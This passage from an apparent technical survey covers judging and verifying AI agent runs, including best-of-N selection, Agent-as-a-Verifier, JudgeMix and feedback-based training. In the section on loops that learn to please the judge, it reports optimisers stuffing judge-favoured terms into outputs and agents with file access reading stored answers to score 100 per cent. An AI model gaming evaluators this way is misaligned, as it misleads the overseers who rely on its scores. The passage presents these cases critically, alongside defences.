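$$R(\tau) = \frac{1}{CK}\sum_{c,k} E_{ck}(\tau), \qquad E_{ck}(\tau) = \sum_{g} \phi_g\, p_{ck}(g).$$

Here $\tau$ is the run, $C$ is the number of criteria and $K$ is the number of repeats. $E_{ck}$ is the expected score from judgment $k$ on criterion $c$, $p_{ck}(g)$ is the probability of level $g$ in that judgment, and $\phi_g$ is the numerical value of level $g$. For coding agents, the three criteria are whether the run meets the task's requirements, whether the output has the expected format, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure. With the usual eight repeats, each pair of runs takes 24 judgments.

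To choose among N runs, the method rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 and turns each comparison into a soft win:

$$P(\tau_i \succ \tau_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_i - R_j)}}.$$

A tournament decides which pairs to compare:

1. In the ring pass, the runs form a circle in random order, and the judge compares each one with its neighbour, which evens out position bias.
2. The $k$ runs with the highest average win become the pivots.
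3. The judge compares every other run with each pivot, and the pivots with one another. The run with the highest average win over all its comparisons is the winner.

With $N$ runs and $k$ pivots, the tournament takes at most $N + k(N-k) + k(k-1)/2$ comparisons. For 20 runs and three pivots that is 74, while comparing every pair takes 190. Kwok and colleagues tested the tournament on 20 runs per task from Terminal-Bench V2, where a single run succeeded 52.6 per cent of the time. Choosing a run with one pivot raised the success rate to 65.8 per cent, nine pivots raised it to 67.1 per cent, and comparing every pair raised it to 67.4 per cent. Comparing every pair took about five times as many comparisons as using one pivot and gained 1.6 percentage points.

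### How much the finer scores help

On pairs of one good and one bad run from Terminal-Bench, a standard judge gave both runs the same score 26.7 per cent of the time with one judgment per run and 5.5 per cent of the time with 16. The expected scores never tied. Moving from the coarsest scale to one with 20 levels raised pairwise accuracy from 73.1 to 77.5 per cent, and going from one judgment to 16 raised it from 74.7 to 77.5 per cent. Accuracy was between 75.2 and 76.4 per cent with any single criterion and 78.3 per cent with all three. These gains overlap, so they can't be added together.

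Part of the advantage over standard judges comes from how the researchers counted ties. In one test, they had GPT-5.5, whose token probabilities are not public, write an analysis of both runs, then passed the analysis to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which supplied the probabilities. Accuracy with one judgment was 80.1 per cent, compared with 74.9 per cent for GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores. But a pair counted as correct only if the good run scored higher, so all of GPT-5.5's ties, 10.9 per cent of pairs, counted as errors. Breaking those ties at random would raise GPT-5.5's accuracy to about 80.4 per cent, which would eliminate the difference.

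The finer scores did help on one hard pair of runs that the researchers studied closely. Both runs rewrote a slow database query, but only one properly checked that the output stayed the same. In 100 judgments on a five-level scale, a standard judge preferred that run 12 times and tied the two 88 times, which amounts to 56 correct choices if ties are broken at random. Expected scores picked the better run 69 times on the same scale and 77 times on the 20-level scale.

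The following table gives the results of the full method with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

| Benchmark | Single run | Chosen run | Perfect chooser | Share of gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 (5 runs) | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| SWE-bench Verified (3 runs) | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

The gain on Terminal-Bench is about three of 89 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the three runs came from three different models, and 76.1 per cent is their average. The best of the three, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 76.8 per cent on its own, and the method improved on that by only 1.4 points. On both benchmarks, the method missed most of the available gain. Still, the judge was an older and cheaper model than GPT-5.5, which produced the Terminal-Bench runs, so a judge need not be as capable as the agent to be useful.

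Kwok and colleagues also tried the scores as an extra reward in reinforcement learning. Training with the success reward alone took about 1.8 times as many steps to reach the same success rate on a simulated robot task, and about 1.1 times as many on maths problems. They did not test this on long agent runs.

### Agent-as-a-Verifier

A judge that only reads the record of a run can miss faults that the record doesn't show. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), LLM agents inspect the files the run produced and execute checks on them. One verifier breaks the original agent's account of its work into separate claims. Another sees only the task and basic facts about the starting files, and writes down what the task requires. Because this second verifier doesn't see the original agent's account, that agent cannot narrow the goal to, say, passing the tests it was given.

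A critic then looks for cases that would pass the checks but break the requirement, and for correct solutions that the checks would reject. Three more agents propose a procedure for each check, run it and review the evidence. Finally, an ordinary program uses the evidence to assign one of five verdicts, from "verified" to "refuted". A check that crashes or can't run never counts in a candidate's favour, and only conclusive evidence can refute a candidate.

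Sun and colleagues compared two ways of choosing among five recorded runs on each of 89 Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks. Agent-as-a-Verifier chose a passing run on 80 tasks, and LLM-as-a-Verifier, using the same model, did so on 74. The maximum possible was 86, because all five runs failed on three tasks. All five passed on another 50, so the choice mattered on only 36 tasks. Agent-as-a-Verifier chose a passing run on 30 of those, and LLM-as-a-Verifier on 24.

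The lead of six tasks probably overstates the benefit of running checks. The model did not provide token probabilities, so LLM-as-a-Verifier had to use plain scores. Its best reported set-up, with a different model, reached about 78 on the same runs. Sun and colleagues also counted a task as solved if any of the runs tied for first place passed. A developer would have to pick one of the tied runs, and would sometimes pick one that failed.

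The method's six misses had three causes. On two tasks, it verified a bad run because the checks used the agent's own work as the reference for correctness. On two others, it refuted the only good run because it read the task too literally. On the last two, the sandbox could not run the decisive checks.

In one case, Agent-as-a-Verifier found a fault that the benchmark's own tests had missed. The task was to write a fast program that finds the largest eigenvalue of a small matrix and a matching eigenvector. One solution passed the official tests, which checked correctness on one random matrix of each size and did not check the answers in the speed test. Agent-as-a-Verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one for which the solution broke the stated requirement. A training pipeline that relied on the official tests would have kept this run as a good example.

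Checking a run this way took tens of minutes, while generating it took about three minutes and cost two cents. LLM-as-a-Verifier takes seconds per comparison. It therefore makes sense to use the slow checks only on the few runs that score highest on a faster evaluator.

### Why more candidates can make the result worse

In the worked example, extra candidates eventually stop helping but never hurt. They can hurt when some bad runs score higher than the good ones. Suppose again that 30 per cent of runs are good, and the evaluator ranks them all correctly except for 2 per cent of runs, which are failures that get the highest possible score. The choice succeeds if the candidates include a good run and none of these overrated ones:

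$$0.98^N - 0.68^N.$$

The highest-scoring run is a good one 71 per cent of the time with four candidates, 81 per cent with eight, 72 per cent with 16, 52 per cent with 32 and 27 per cent with 64. With 64 candidates, the evaluator does worse than a random choice, even though its AUC is 0.97. The winner's average score keeps rising as candidates are added, because choosing the highest score selects overrated runs as readily as good ones.

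Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give the general formula. Let $u$ be a run's position in the score ranking, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and $Q(u)$ the share of runs at that position that are good. Best-of-N then succeeds with probability

$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du.$$

All positions in the score ranking count equally when there is one candidate, but with 64 candidates nearly half the weight falls on the top 1 per cent. Scoring errors there can therefore lead to a bad choice while barely affecting the AUC. Only the order of the scores affects which run is chosen. Success can fall as N grows only if $Q(u)$ falls somewhere, meaning that some higher-scored runs succeed less often than lower-scored ones.

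Whether that happens depends on how common very large scoring errors are. Suppose each score is the true quality plus an independent error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, huge errors are so rare that an extreme score most likely reflects high quality, and adding candidates keeps helping. Laplace errors have longer tails, and the gain levels off. With still heavier tails, an extreme score is more likely to come from a large error, and the selected run eventually does no better on average than a random one. If the errors are largest for bad runs, the selected run can be worse on average than a random one even when the errors are normally distributed.

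Gui and colleagues looked for this in public data with 32 responses per prompt, scored by 13 reward models on five kinds of task. In six of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of responses were correct less often than average. All six involved short Python programming problems. One reward model did best with two candidates and had lost 5.9 points by 32. Choosing with any of three others was worse than picking a response at random, even with only two candidates, and by 32 the gap was between 7.6 and 17.1 points. The data covered only single responses, and evaluators may have more ways to go wrong on agent runs.

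In *SkillTV-Bench*, Han, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested judges on runs by agents that use written instructions called skills. GPT-5.2 as a judge accepted 47 per cent of the good runs and 51 per cent of the bad ones, so choosing by its verdicts would be slightly worse than choosing at random. A majority vote of judges accepted about 70 per cent of the bad runs, and an agent acting as a judge, which could inspect the files, accepted about 67 per cent. Han and colleagues then gave this agent a guide to checking runs, refined on its mistakes in other tasks. With the guide, the run it chose from ten succeeded 45.5 per cent of the time, compared with 22.9 per cent for a single run.

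### Soft selection

Soft best-of-N reduces the risk from overrated runs by not always taking the top one. It draws candidate $i$ with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\beta R_i/\sigma}}{\sum_j e^{\beta R_j/\sigma}},$$

where $R_i$ is the candidate's score, $\sigma$ the typical spread of scores and $\beta$ sets how strongly to favour high ones. With $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and a very large $\beta$ gives ordinary best-of-N. If two scores differ by one $\sigma$, then $\beta = 2$ makes the higher one about seven times as likely to win.

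Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, tested this on a simulated robot arm. The robot's policy proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements at a time, and a simulator predicted how safe and useful each would be. The researchers added errors to the predictions so they could compare each predicted score with the true one.

On 60 tasks, increasing the number of candidates from one to 75 with the faulty predictors raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8 to 47.0 per cent, compared with 49.8 per cent with a perfect predictor. But results got worse on some tasks. When the robot had to place a frying pan, going from 5 to 75 candidates raised the average predicted score from 0.12 to 0.20, while the true score fell from slightly above zero to slightly below it. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton reported that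 true quality rose and then fell for language models.

The predictors made errors in the positions of objects and in how strongly the arm responded to commands. With 75 candidates, soft selection helped mainly with errors in the arm's response. When the simulated arm responded too weakly, $\beta = 16$ raised safe completion from 48.7 to 53.0 per cent, and when it responded too strongly, $\beta = 8$ raised it from 47.8 to 52.2 per cent. With errors in position, the best result was 45.8 per cent, up from 44.5. No single value of $\beta$ was best throughout. Each figure comes from 600 attempts, so even the larger gains are only about 1.5 standard errors.

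Soft selection also doesn't identify which high-scoring candidates are overrated. Even when the choice was limited to actions predicted to be safe, unsafe choices rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. Khattar and colleagues then tried adjusting the relative weights of safety and progress to fit the predictor's errors. This slightly improved results when the simulated arm responded too strongly, but when it responded too weakly, safe completion fell from 54.2 to 48.8 per cent. Getting better evidence about each candidate addresses the problem more directly than using the same scores differently.

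### How many candidates to make

A developer can find a good N from one labelled set of runs, without repeating the experiment for each value. Make K runs per task, label them, and sort them from the lowest score to the highest. If $r_{(j)}$ is 1 when the run in position $j$ is good and 0 otherwise, the expected success of best-of-N is

$$\hat V_N = \sum_{j=N}^{K} \frac{\binom{j-1}{N-1}}{\binom{K}{N}}\; r_{(j)}.$$

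The fraction is the chance that run $j$ has the highest score among N runs drawn from the K. In the earlier four-run example, evaluator 2 ranked a good run first, two bad runs next and a good run last. The run it selects is therefore good 50 per cent of the time when N is 1 or 2, 75 per cent when N is 3 and 100 per cent when N is 4. A real estimate averages this curve over many tasks.

A sensible N is the point where the curve flattens or starts to fall. Suvarna and colleagues got most of the gain on the easier benchmark within about eight runs, while on Terminal-Bench 2.1 the gain continued up to 32. The curve doesn't cover values of N above K. A fault that affects one run in 1,000 will rarely appear in sets of 32, but it could determine which run is selected from 1,000 candidates.

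Choosing N on one set of tasks and checking it on another is also important. When Gui and colleagues did this, limiting N and soft selection each gained 9.2 points over always using 32 candidates in the six bad combinations. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted which combinations needed a limit almost as well as their test of the top scores, so an evaluator's poor ordering of pairs is a reason to keep N small even without that test.

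N can vary from task to task. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tests a version that stops sampling once the evaluator is confident enough. With the pass/fail evaluator in the worked example, making up to eight runs and stopping at the first accepted one gives the same 74 per cent success but takes 3.1 runs on average instead of eight. The runs then have to happen one after another, which is slower if the developer could otherwise do them in parallel.

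The clearest warning sign is that the winners' scores keep rising with N while their success on labelled tasks doesn't. Labelling some of the winners and some runs ranked just below them also helps, because a higher failure rate among the winners suggests a fault at the top of the ranking. Without labels, a developer can still check whether the evaluator accepts nearly every candidate, or whether the winners increasingly share a feature such as length or a confident closing message. If the chosen runs do worse than randomly chosen ones, as they did with the benchmark-trained OpenHands critic, the developer should stop using that evaluator to choose runs.

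## Feeding judgments back while a run is being made

Best-of-N scores a run only after it has finished. If an agent misreads a file at step 3 of a 40-step run, it may waste the remaining 37 steps before the run is scored. A developer can instead use the evaluator's output while the agent is still working. The agent can revise a piece of work after reading a critique, a search procedure can try several next steps and continue from the most promising, or a judge can check each proposed step, with a stronger model replacing the bad ones.

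| Procedure | What comes back | When it stops | What the training text contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revising an attempt | Error logs, test reports or a written critique | When the checks pass or the rounds run out | The critique and the repair, or only the repaired version |
| Branching | A score or ranking for each possible step | After a fixed amount of search | Better and worse steps, without the scores |
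| Intervening at a step | A yes or no, and a replacement for a rejected step | When the run ends | The stronger model's actions, without the verdicts |

An evaluator's mistakes now change the run itself. A false alarm, for example, can lead an agent to "repair" code that worked.

Developers also have to decide whether to keep the critique in the training text. Compiler errors and test output will still be available when the agent is in use, so training on runs that contain them teaches it a skill it can apply. A critic's comments usually won't be available, but deleting them from a finished run is risky. If the critic wrote that the fault was in the date parser, the remaining text shows the agent opening the date parser for no visible reason, and a model trained on it learns to guess. KAT-Coder-V2.5 avoids this by regenerating the run without the hint.

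### Revising work after a critique

*Agent2World* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a revision loop for agents that write simulated environments. A developer agent turns a description into a PDDL or Python program that computes the effect of each action. One testing agent writes unit tests for the program. Another tries to carry out tasks inside it, which exposes faults such as unreachable goals. The developer agent then uses the error logs and a test report to revise the program. The loop ends when all checks pass or after two or three rounds, depending on the benchmark.

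For training data, Hu and colleagues kept 1,526 GPT-4.1-mini runs whose final program passed. These runs include the failed drafts, test reports and repairs, which a filter on single attempts would not keep. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on them raised its share of valid PDDL programs from 27.7 to 44.6 per cent. The testing agents helped the model both before and after training, so it may have become better at repairs without writing better first drafts. The results also don't separate the effect of training on the repair steps from that of training on the correct final programs.

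If the loss covers every turn of such a run, the model also learns to write the faulty first draft. A developer can exclude the draft's tokens from the loss but keep the draft in the history, because the model needs it as context for the repair.

Extra rounds did not always help. The last version beat the first on 93 per cent of text games and 69 per cent of physics simulations, and was never worse on either. On PDDL programs, it was better in 14 per cent of cases and worse in 7 per cent. Keeping the best-scoring version therefore makes more sense than keeping the last one. Each round also gives the evaluator another chance to accept bad work, just as extra attempts at a task do.

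An agent that reviews its own work tends to excuse the faults in it. *DeepPresenter* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) addressed this when generating training runs for an agent that makes slide presentations. The agent writes each slide as code and can render it as an image to check for overlapping text or missing pictures. A critic then examines the image and the files in a separate context, without seeing the agent's earlier reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro played both roles, so the critic was independent only in what it saw.

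The critic lists defects and suggests fixes, such as a different text colour. The pipeline inserts this list into the run as a call to the agent's own "think" tool and keeps it in the training text, so the trained model learns to write such critiques itself and runs without the critic once deployed. A filter removes runs in which the agent ignored the critique, since they would teach the model to notice a fault and continue without fixing it.

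On the same 300 runs, the critic reported 308 layout defects and 101 rendering defects, while the agent's own reviews reported 212 and 43. Some of the extra reports may be false alarms. Fine-tuning on 300 runs made with the critic raised the model's average score from 3.82 to 4.02 out of 5, compared with 3.94 for 300 runs made without it. A difference of 0.08 on 128 test presentations is small, and GPT-5 judged two of the three parts of the score. Filtering made a larger difference in the full data set of 802 runs, where the model scored 4.19 with the filters and 4.03 without them.

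### Branching from promising steps

Putta, Mills and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Q*, used tree search to train agents on websites. At each page, the model proposes several actions. The same base model, prompted as a critic, ranks them by repeatedly picking the best of those left. The search tries an action, follows it to the end of the task, and records the result (1 for success, 0 for failure) for every action along the way. To decide which action to explore next, it picks the one with the highest value of

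$$Q(h,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{1 + N(h')}}.$$

Here $h$ is the current page and history, $Q(h,a)$ is the average result after action $a$, $N$ counts visits, and $h'$ is the page the action leads to. The second term favours actions the search has rarely tried, and $c$ sets how strongly.

After the search, each action gets a final value

$$Q = \alpha\,Q_{\text{search}} + (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{critic}},$$

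which mixes its average result with its rank. If the values of two actions on the same page differ by more than a threshold, they become a training pair. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then raises the probability of the better action relative to the worse one. The agent never reads the ranking, and the training text doesn't include it.

On the restaurant booking site OpenTable, fine-tuning on 600 successful runs raised Llama 3 70B's success rate from 18.6 to 67.2 per cent. Further training on preferences between whole runs raised it to 71.8 per cent, while using Agent Q's preferences between steps instead raised it to 81.7 per cent. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, step-level preferences gained only 0.9 points over whole-run preferences. WebShop tasks take about half as many steps as OpenTable tasks, and Putta and colleagues suggest that the final result alone is enough to learn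 from in short tasks.

Searching while the agent is in use helped more. On WebShop, it raised the success rate of the starting model, which had already been fine-tuned on demonstrations, from 28.6 to 48.4 per cent. On OpenTable, it raised the success rate of the model trained with Agent Q from 81.7 to 95.4 per cent. But the search has to return to earlier pages and try other actions, which is easy in a sandbox but may be impossible on a live website if the agent can't undo a booking.

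### JudgeMix

Step-level judgments can also be used with less compute, by following one run and correcting it along the way. *JudgeMix* (Hsieh, Hu and colleagues at Apple, 2026) does this to produce data for supervised fine-tuning. An expert model's runs show only the situations the expert gets into, so a weaker model trained on them has no example of what to do after a mistake the expert never made. The weaker model's own runs do show the situations it gets into, but they seldom succeed.

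JudgeMix combines the two models:

1. The target model, which is the one to be trained, proposes an action.
2. A judge reads the task, the history and the proposal, and accepts or rejects it.
3. The environment executes an accepted action. If the judge rejects the action, the expert writes a replacement and the environment executes that instead.
4. After a rejection, the pipeline also tries the bad action on the side and records the error state it leads to. The main run continues without it.
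5. For every state in the main run and every error state, the expert writes the action it would take. These actions are the training targets.

The expert is also the judge. Hsieh and colleagues used GLM-5.1 in both roles on AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in simulated phone apps, and GLM-5.2 on AutomationBench, which simulates business software. They prompted the judge to be strict and listed ten requirements for the agent, such as looking up a function's documentation before calling it and not inventing account numbers or email addresses.

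When the judge accepts an action, the run continues with the target model's choice, but the training target is still the expert's. Training on it could replace a good habit with a different one for no benefit. JudgeMix therefore gives these steps a lower weight:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\omega_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t^* \mid h_t)\right], \qquad \omega_t = \begin{cases} w & \text{if the judge accepts the target model's action} \\ 1 & \text{if it rejects it.} \end{cases}$$

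Here $a_t^*$ is the expert's action and $w$ is between 0 and 1. With $w = 0$, the model learns only from states where its proposal was wrong.

Missing a wrong step and rejecting a good one have different effects here. Suppose the target model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and any wrong step ruins the run. A 15-step run then succeeds 46 per cent of the time. If the judge catches 80 per cent of the wrong steps and the expert always fixes those, 86 per cent of runs succeed and the expert writes 4 per cent of the steps. If the judge also rejects 10 per cent of the good steps, the success rate stays the same, but the expert writes 13.5 per cent of the steps, so the runs look less like the target model's own. Missed errors also affect training, because the expert's correction gets the low weight $w$.

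### How JudgeMix compares

Hsieh and colleagues generated eight runs per training task with each method and fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Their version of random intervention follows DAgger, a method from 2011. At each step, a coin toss decides whether the target model or the expert acts. The table below gives pass@1 in per cent, averaged over eight evaluation runs.

| Training data | AppWorld, 2B | AppWorld, 9B | AutomationBench, 9B | AutomationBench, unseen domain, 9B |
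|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 25.2 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| RFT on the target model's runs | not possible | 52.4 | 7.6 | 4.5 |
| Expert's successful runs | 32.1 | 77.4 | 17.8 | 8.6 |
| Random intervention | 35.6 | 77.0 | 21.0 | 15.0 |
| JudgeMix | 40.9 | 78.7 | 28.5 | 15.1 |

RFT was impossible for the 2-billion-parameter model because none of its 720 runs succeeded. JudgeMix helped most when the target model was weak. For the larger model on AppWorld, JudgeMix beat the expert's runs by only 1.3 points, although its lead was 4.8 points on a harder set of tasks with unfamiliar apps. On AutomationBench, its advantage over random intervention was 7.5 points on familiar kinds of work but disappeared in a domain that the training data didn't cover.

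The ablations suggest that the error states matter a lot for weak models. Without them, the smaller model's AppWorld score fell from 40.9 to 33.4, below the score for random intervention. This is probably because a judge that removes mistakes from a run also removes the examples of recovering from them. Random intervention leaves many of the target model's mistakes in place, and the expert shows what to do next. The larger model, which makes fewer mistakes, lost only 1.2 points without the error states.

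This makes it hard to say how much the timing of the expert's help contributes. JudgeMix still beat random intervention by 2.7 points for the smaller model when all steps were weighted equally, and Hsieh and colleagues attribute this to the timing. But that version of JudgeMix also had the error states and kept only successful runs, whereas random intervention kept all runs. Timing clearly made the runs themselves more successful, since 78.5 per cent of JudgeMix's runs with the smaller model solved the task, compared with 51.2 per cent under random intervention.

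Lowering the weight on accepted steps gave modest gains on AppWorld. The larger model did best with $w = 0$, which raised its score from 77.5 to 78.7 on the ordinary tasks and from 66.2 to 69.8 on the harder ones. The smaller model did best with $w = 0.5$, improving from 38.3 to 40.9. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that a weak model can pick the right action for poor reasons, so it still benefits from the expert's version. On AutomationBench, the full method's results are identical to those with equal weights, so the other parts of the method produced the whole gain there.

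JudgeMix also worked when no task verifier removed failed runs. Without the verifier, the smaller model's AppWorld score rose from 40.9 to 42.6, while the larger model's fell from 78.7 to 77.5, slightly below the 77.9 from training on unfiltered expert runs. On the harder tasks, the larger model still scored 69.1, compared with 60.7 from unfiltered expert runs. Checking each step can therefore replace much of the final check, at least when the judge is a strong model that knows the environment well. The evidence that this judge is accurate is indirect. Removing the steps it rejected from the larger model's RFT data raised the AppWorld score from 52.4 to 59.2.

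The method needs a judge call for every proposed step and an expert action for every recorded state. With $w = 0$, a developer could skip the expert's actions for accepted steps, since they don't affect the loss. Trying rejected actions outside the main run also requires a copy of the environment or a way to undo changes. The data are specific to one target model, so a new model needs new runs. Higher success rates offset part of this extra work. The smaller model took 31.6 steps per run on its own and never succeeded, while its JudgeMix runs averaged 14.7 steps.

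### Written feedback compared with a score

A score tells the model how good an attempt was, while a written critique can also tell it what to change. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, compared the two. Llama 3.1 8B answered a problem, the much larger Qwen3-235B wrote a critique, and Llama tried again. The critic would not be available in use, so the training treats the revised answer as a reply to the original question, with the first attempt and the critique removed. For a revised answer $y'_i$ to question $x$, the update follows

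$$A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y'_i \mid x), \qquad A_i = R(y'_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R(y_j),$$

where $R$ is the reward and $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are the first attempts.

Subtracting the average reward of the first attempts matters when critiques work well. Suppose 20 per cent of first attempts are correct and all revised answers are. Each revised answer then has $A_i = 0.8$. GRPO would normally subtract the average reward of the revised answers, which gives zero, so the model would learn nothing from a critique that always worked.

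On Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle, GRPO with scores alone reached 37.3 per cent accuracy on the first attempt. Adding a critique and a second attempt gave 35.2 per cent, because the model learned to use critiques without getting better at answering unaided. Training the model to give the revised answers in reply to the original question gave 80.2 per cent, and training it to predict the critique gave 88.0 per cent. On the maths benchmark MATH500, these two methods made much smaller gains, reaching 54.8 and 56.7 per cent, compared with 52.6 per cent for scores alone.

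Song and colleagues also replaced the critique with a sentence that only marked the answer correct or incorrect. This worked less well, so the content of the critique mattered. But the critic had about 30 times as many parameters as the model it critiqued, so part of the benefit probably came from the larger model's knowledge.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, avoid this problem by using the model as its own teacher. The model answers a question, and the pipeline collects feedback $f$, such as an error message or a correct answer from another of the model's attempts. The model then rereads its original answer with the feedback in its prompt. Each token $y_t$ gets the score

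$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point. If the feedback lowers a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.1, the score is about −1.6 and training makes the token less likely. A token whose probability doesn't change gets a score of 0. The feedback never appears in the prompt that the model learns to answer.

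On recent LiveCodeBench programming problems, this method raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy to 48.8 per cent, compared with 41.2 per cent for GRPO. Averaging the token scores into one number per answer still beat GRPO, so the advantage came partly from the feedback and partly from identifying which tokens to change. In a shorter test of different kinds of feedback, accuracy was 39.9 per cent with error output alone, 42.6 per cent with a correct answer alone, and 48.3 per cent with both. Error messages alone may therefore be no better than a plain score. The method also depends on how well the model can interpret the feedback, and it did worse than GRPO with the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B.

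*Critique-GRPO* (2025) likewise beat training on scores alone across eight reasoning tasks by learning from both first answers and critique-guided revisions. But *LANPO* (2025) warns that simply adding written feedback to reinforcement learning can leak information about the answer or make the model's behaviour collapse.

Agent runs have many steps, and feedback at the wrong step can do harm. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) gave the teacher a successful run of the same task at every turn. Success fell from 27.2 to 22.5 per cent on tau-bench's retail tasks and from 21.8 to 17.4 per cent on WebShop, probably because the teacher favoured the other run's actions even when the agent had taken a different, workable route. The paper recommends short diagnoses of what went wrong at a given turn. For reasoning problems, a review, *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026),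 similarly finds that complete solutions are the least useful thing to show the teacher and guidance of intermediate detail is the most useful.

Two other methods concentrate feedback on mistakes. *HINT-SD* (Yeo, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines the whole run, picks out the actions that led to the failure and gives feedback only on those. It scored up to 13.6 points higher than giving feedback on every turn and cut the time per training step by more than half. *AHEAD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows the teacher the environment's responses at every step but adds written hints only where the agent went wrong. With a 7-billion-parameter model, success was 13.3 points higher than with GRPO on the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld and 11.0 points higher on WebShop. These results fit JudgeMix's finding that the larger model learned best when training left its accepted steps alone.

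*What and When to Distill* (2026) found a judge's written diagnoses useful only when the judge could handle the long history of a run and reason about it. The method also reduces the weight of this feedback during training, so the environment's reward influences the final model more than the judge does.

### When a loop learns to please the judge

If a loop keeps changing something until a judge approves, it can learn the judge's preferences instead of the task. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running such loops for contract review, legal compliance and code assessment. One LLM rewrote an agent's prompt, an evaluator scored the agent's new output, and the loop kept changes that raised the score. The loops changed prompts, not weights, but they put the same kind of optimization pressure on the evaluator as training would.

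In one case, a judge checked whether the agent's explanations matched those of human reviewers. The judge was more likely to pass explanations that contained certain terms, so the optimiser made the agent begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the agent became no better at finding defects.

Tuning the judge caused a similar problem. Wahi adjusted the prompt of a code-quality judge until it agreed exactly with the reference scores on 80 per cent of 15 code directories. On the full set of 54, the same prompt agreed on only 51.9 per cent. These figures correspond to 12 of 15 and 28 of 54, so the judge agreed on only about 16 of the 39 directories not used for tuning (41 per cent). Fifteen directories were also too few for a precise estimate, since 12 agreements would give a 95 per cent interval of 55 to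 93 per cent even if the judge had not been tuned on them. Part of the drop may come from the labels, since engineers scored only 15 of the 54 directories and a model calibrated to their scores labelled the rest.

Agreement fell from 46.3 to 42.6 per cent over four rounds of rewriting the judge's instructions. Asking for the explanation before the score then raised it to 51.9 per cent, with no change to the rubric. A judge that gives the score first may use the explanation to justify it. The change takes little effort and is worth trying, but the final prompt produced agreement on only three more directories than the original.

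Wahi proposes treating the judge as an adviser and letting fixed rules make the final decision:

- The model that proposes a change cannot apply it and has no access to files. In early runs, agents with file access found stored answers and scored 100 per cent on a set of contract tasks. Without access, they scored 68.1 per cent.
- Simple programs check each change before an LLM reviewer sees it. They limit the number of edits, look for instructions to read files, and confirm that the output format still works. The reviewer cannot overrule a rejection.
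- The optimiser never sees a fixed set of held-out cases, and the loop records only the pass rate on them.
- Each test set includes a "canary", a case that no honest agent can pass. If an agent passes it, someone investigates before trusting the score.
- The loop reruns the tests after each change and undoes the change if the pass rate falls. It gives up after three failed revisions.

Over about 50 rounds, these rules stopped or reversed 13 changes. In six cases, the LLM reviewer had approved a change that then lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent. In the one run with full records, diagnosing, rewriting and reviewing used about 15,000 tokens, compared with about 45 million for running the tests.

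Most of these rules would not catch the preamble of favoured terms. The preamble would also raise the judge's pass rate on the held-out cases, so rerunning the tests would show the same apparent gain. Detecting the problem requires a measure that doesn't depend on the same judge, such as the share of real defects the agent finds. Wahi also notes that the retry loop has this weakness, because each rejection gives the optimiser more information about what the reviewer will accept.

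The same risk applies to training runs that an agent has revised after feedback. Agent2World relies largely on the same testing agents for feedback and for the final filter, so a program that passes in the third round may fit their tests better than it fits the description. JudgeMix uses the benchmark's own verifier as its final filter, and DeepPresenter filters with rules and with models from a different company than its critic. A developer with only one test suite can get some of this protection by showing the agent results from one part of the suite and using the rest only to decide which runs to keep.

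## Weighting training data by score

A filter treats a run that barely passed the same as an excellent one, and it throws away every step of a failed run. Weighting lets the developer set how strongly the model learns from each run or step. The loss becomes

$$L_w(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau \in D} \sum_t w_{\tau,t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t),$$

where $w_{\tau,t}$ is the weight of step $t$ in run $\tau$. A filter is the special case where every step of a run has weight 1 if the run passed and 0 if it failed. Masking gives individual steps a weight of 0. JudgeMix's reduced weight on accepted steps is a graded version of the same idea.

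A masked step stays in the history, as faulty drafts do in revised runs, so the model can learn to recover from a mistake without learning to make it.

Long runs influence this loss more than short ones. If all weights are 1, a 40-step run adds four times as many terms as a 10-step run. A developer who wants the weights to reflect only quality can divide each run's weights by its length.

### Why training on successes raises the expected reward

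Fine-tuning on successful runs trains the model to imitate them, which also raises a lower bound on the expected reward. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) applies this result to language models and traces it to reinforcement learning research from the 1990s and 2000s.

Let $\mu(\tau)$ be the probability of a run under the model that generated the data, and $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ its probability under the policy. Their ratio is $u(\tau) = \pi_\theta(\tau)/\mu(\tau)$. The policy's expected reward can be written as an average over the existing data:

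$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}[u(\tau)\,R(\tau)].$$

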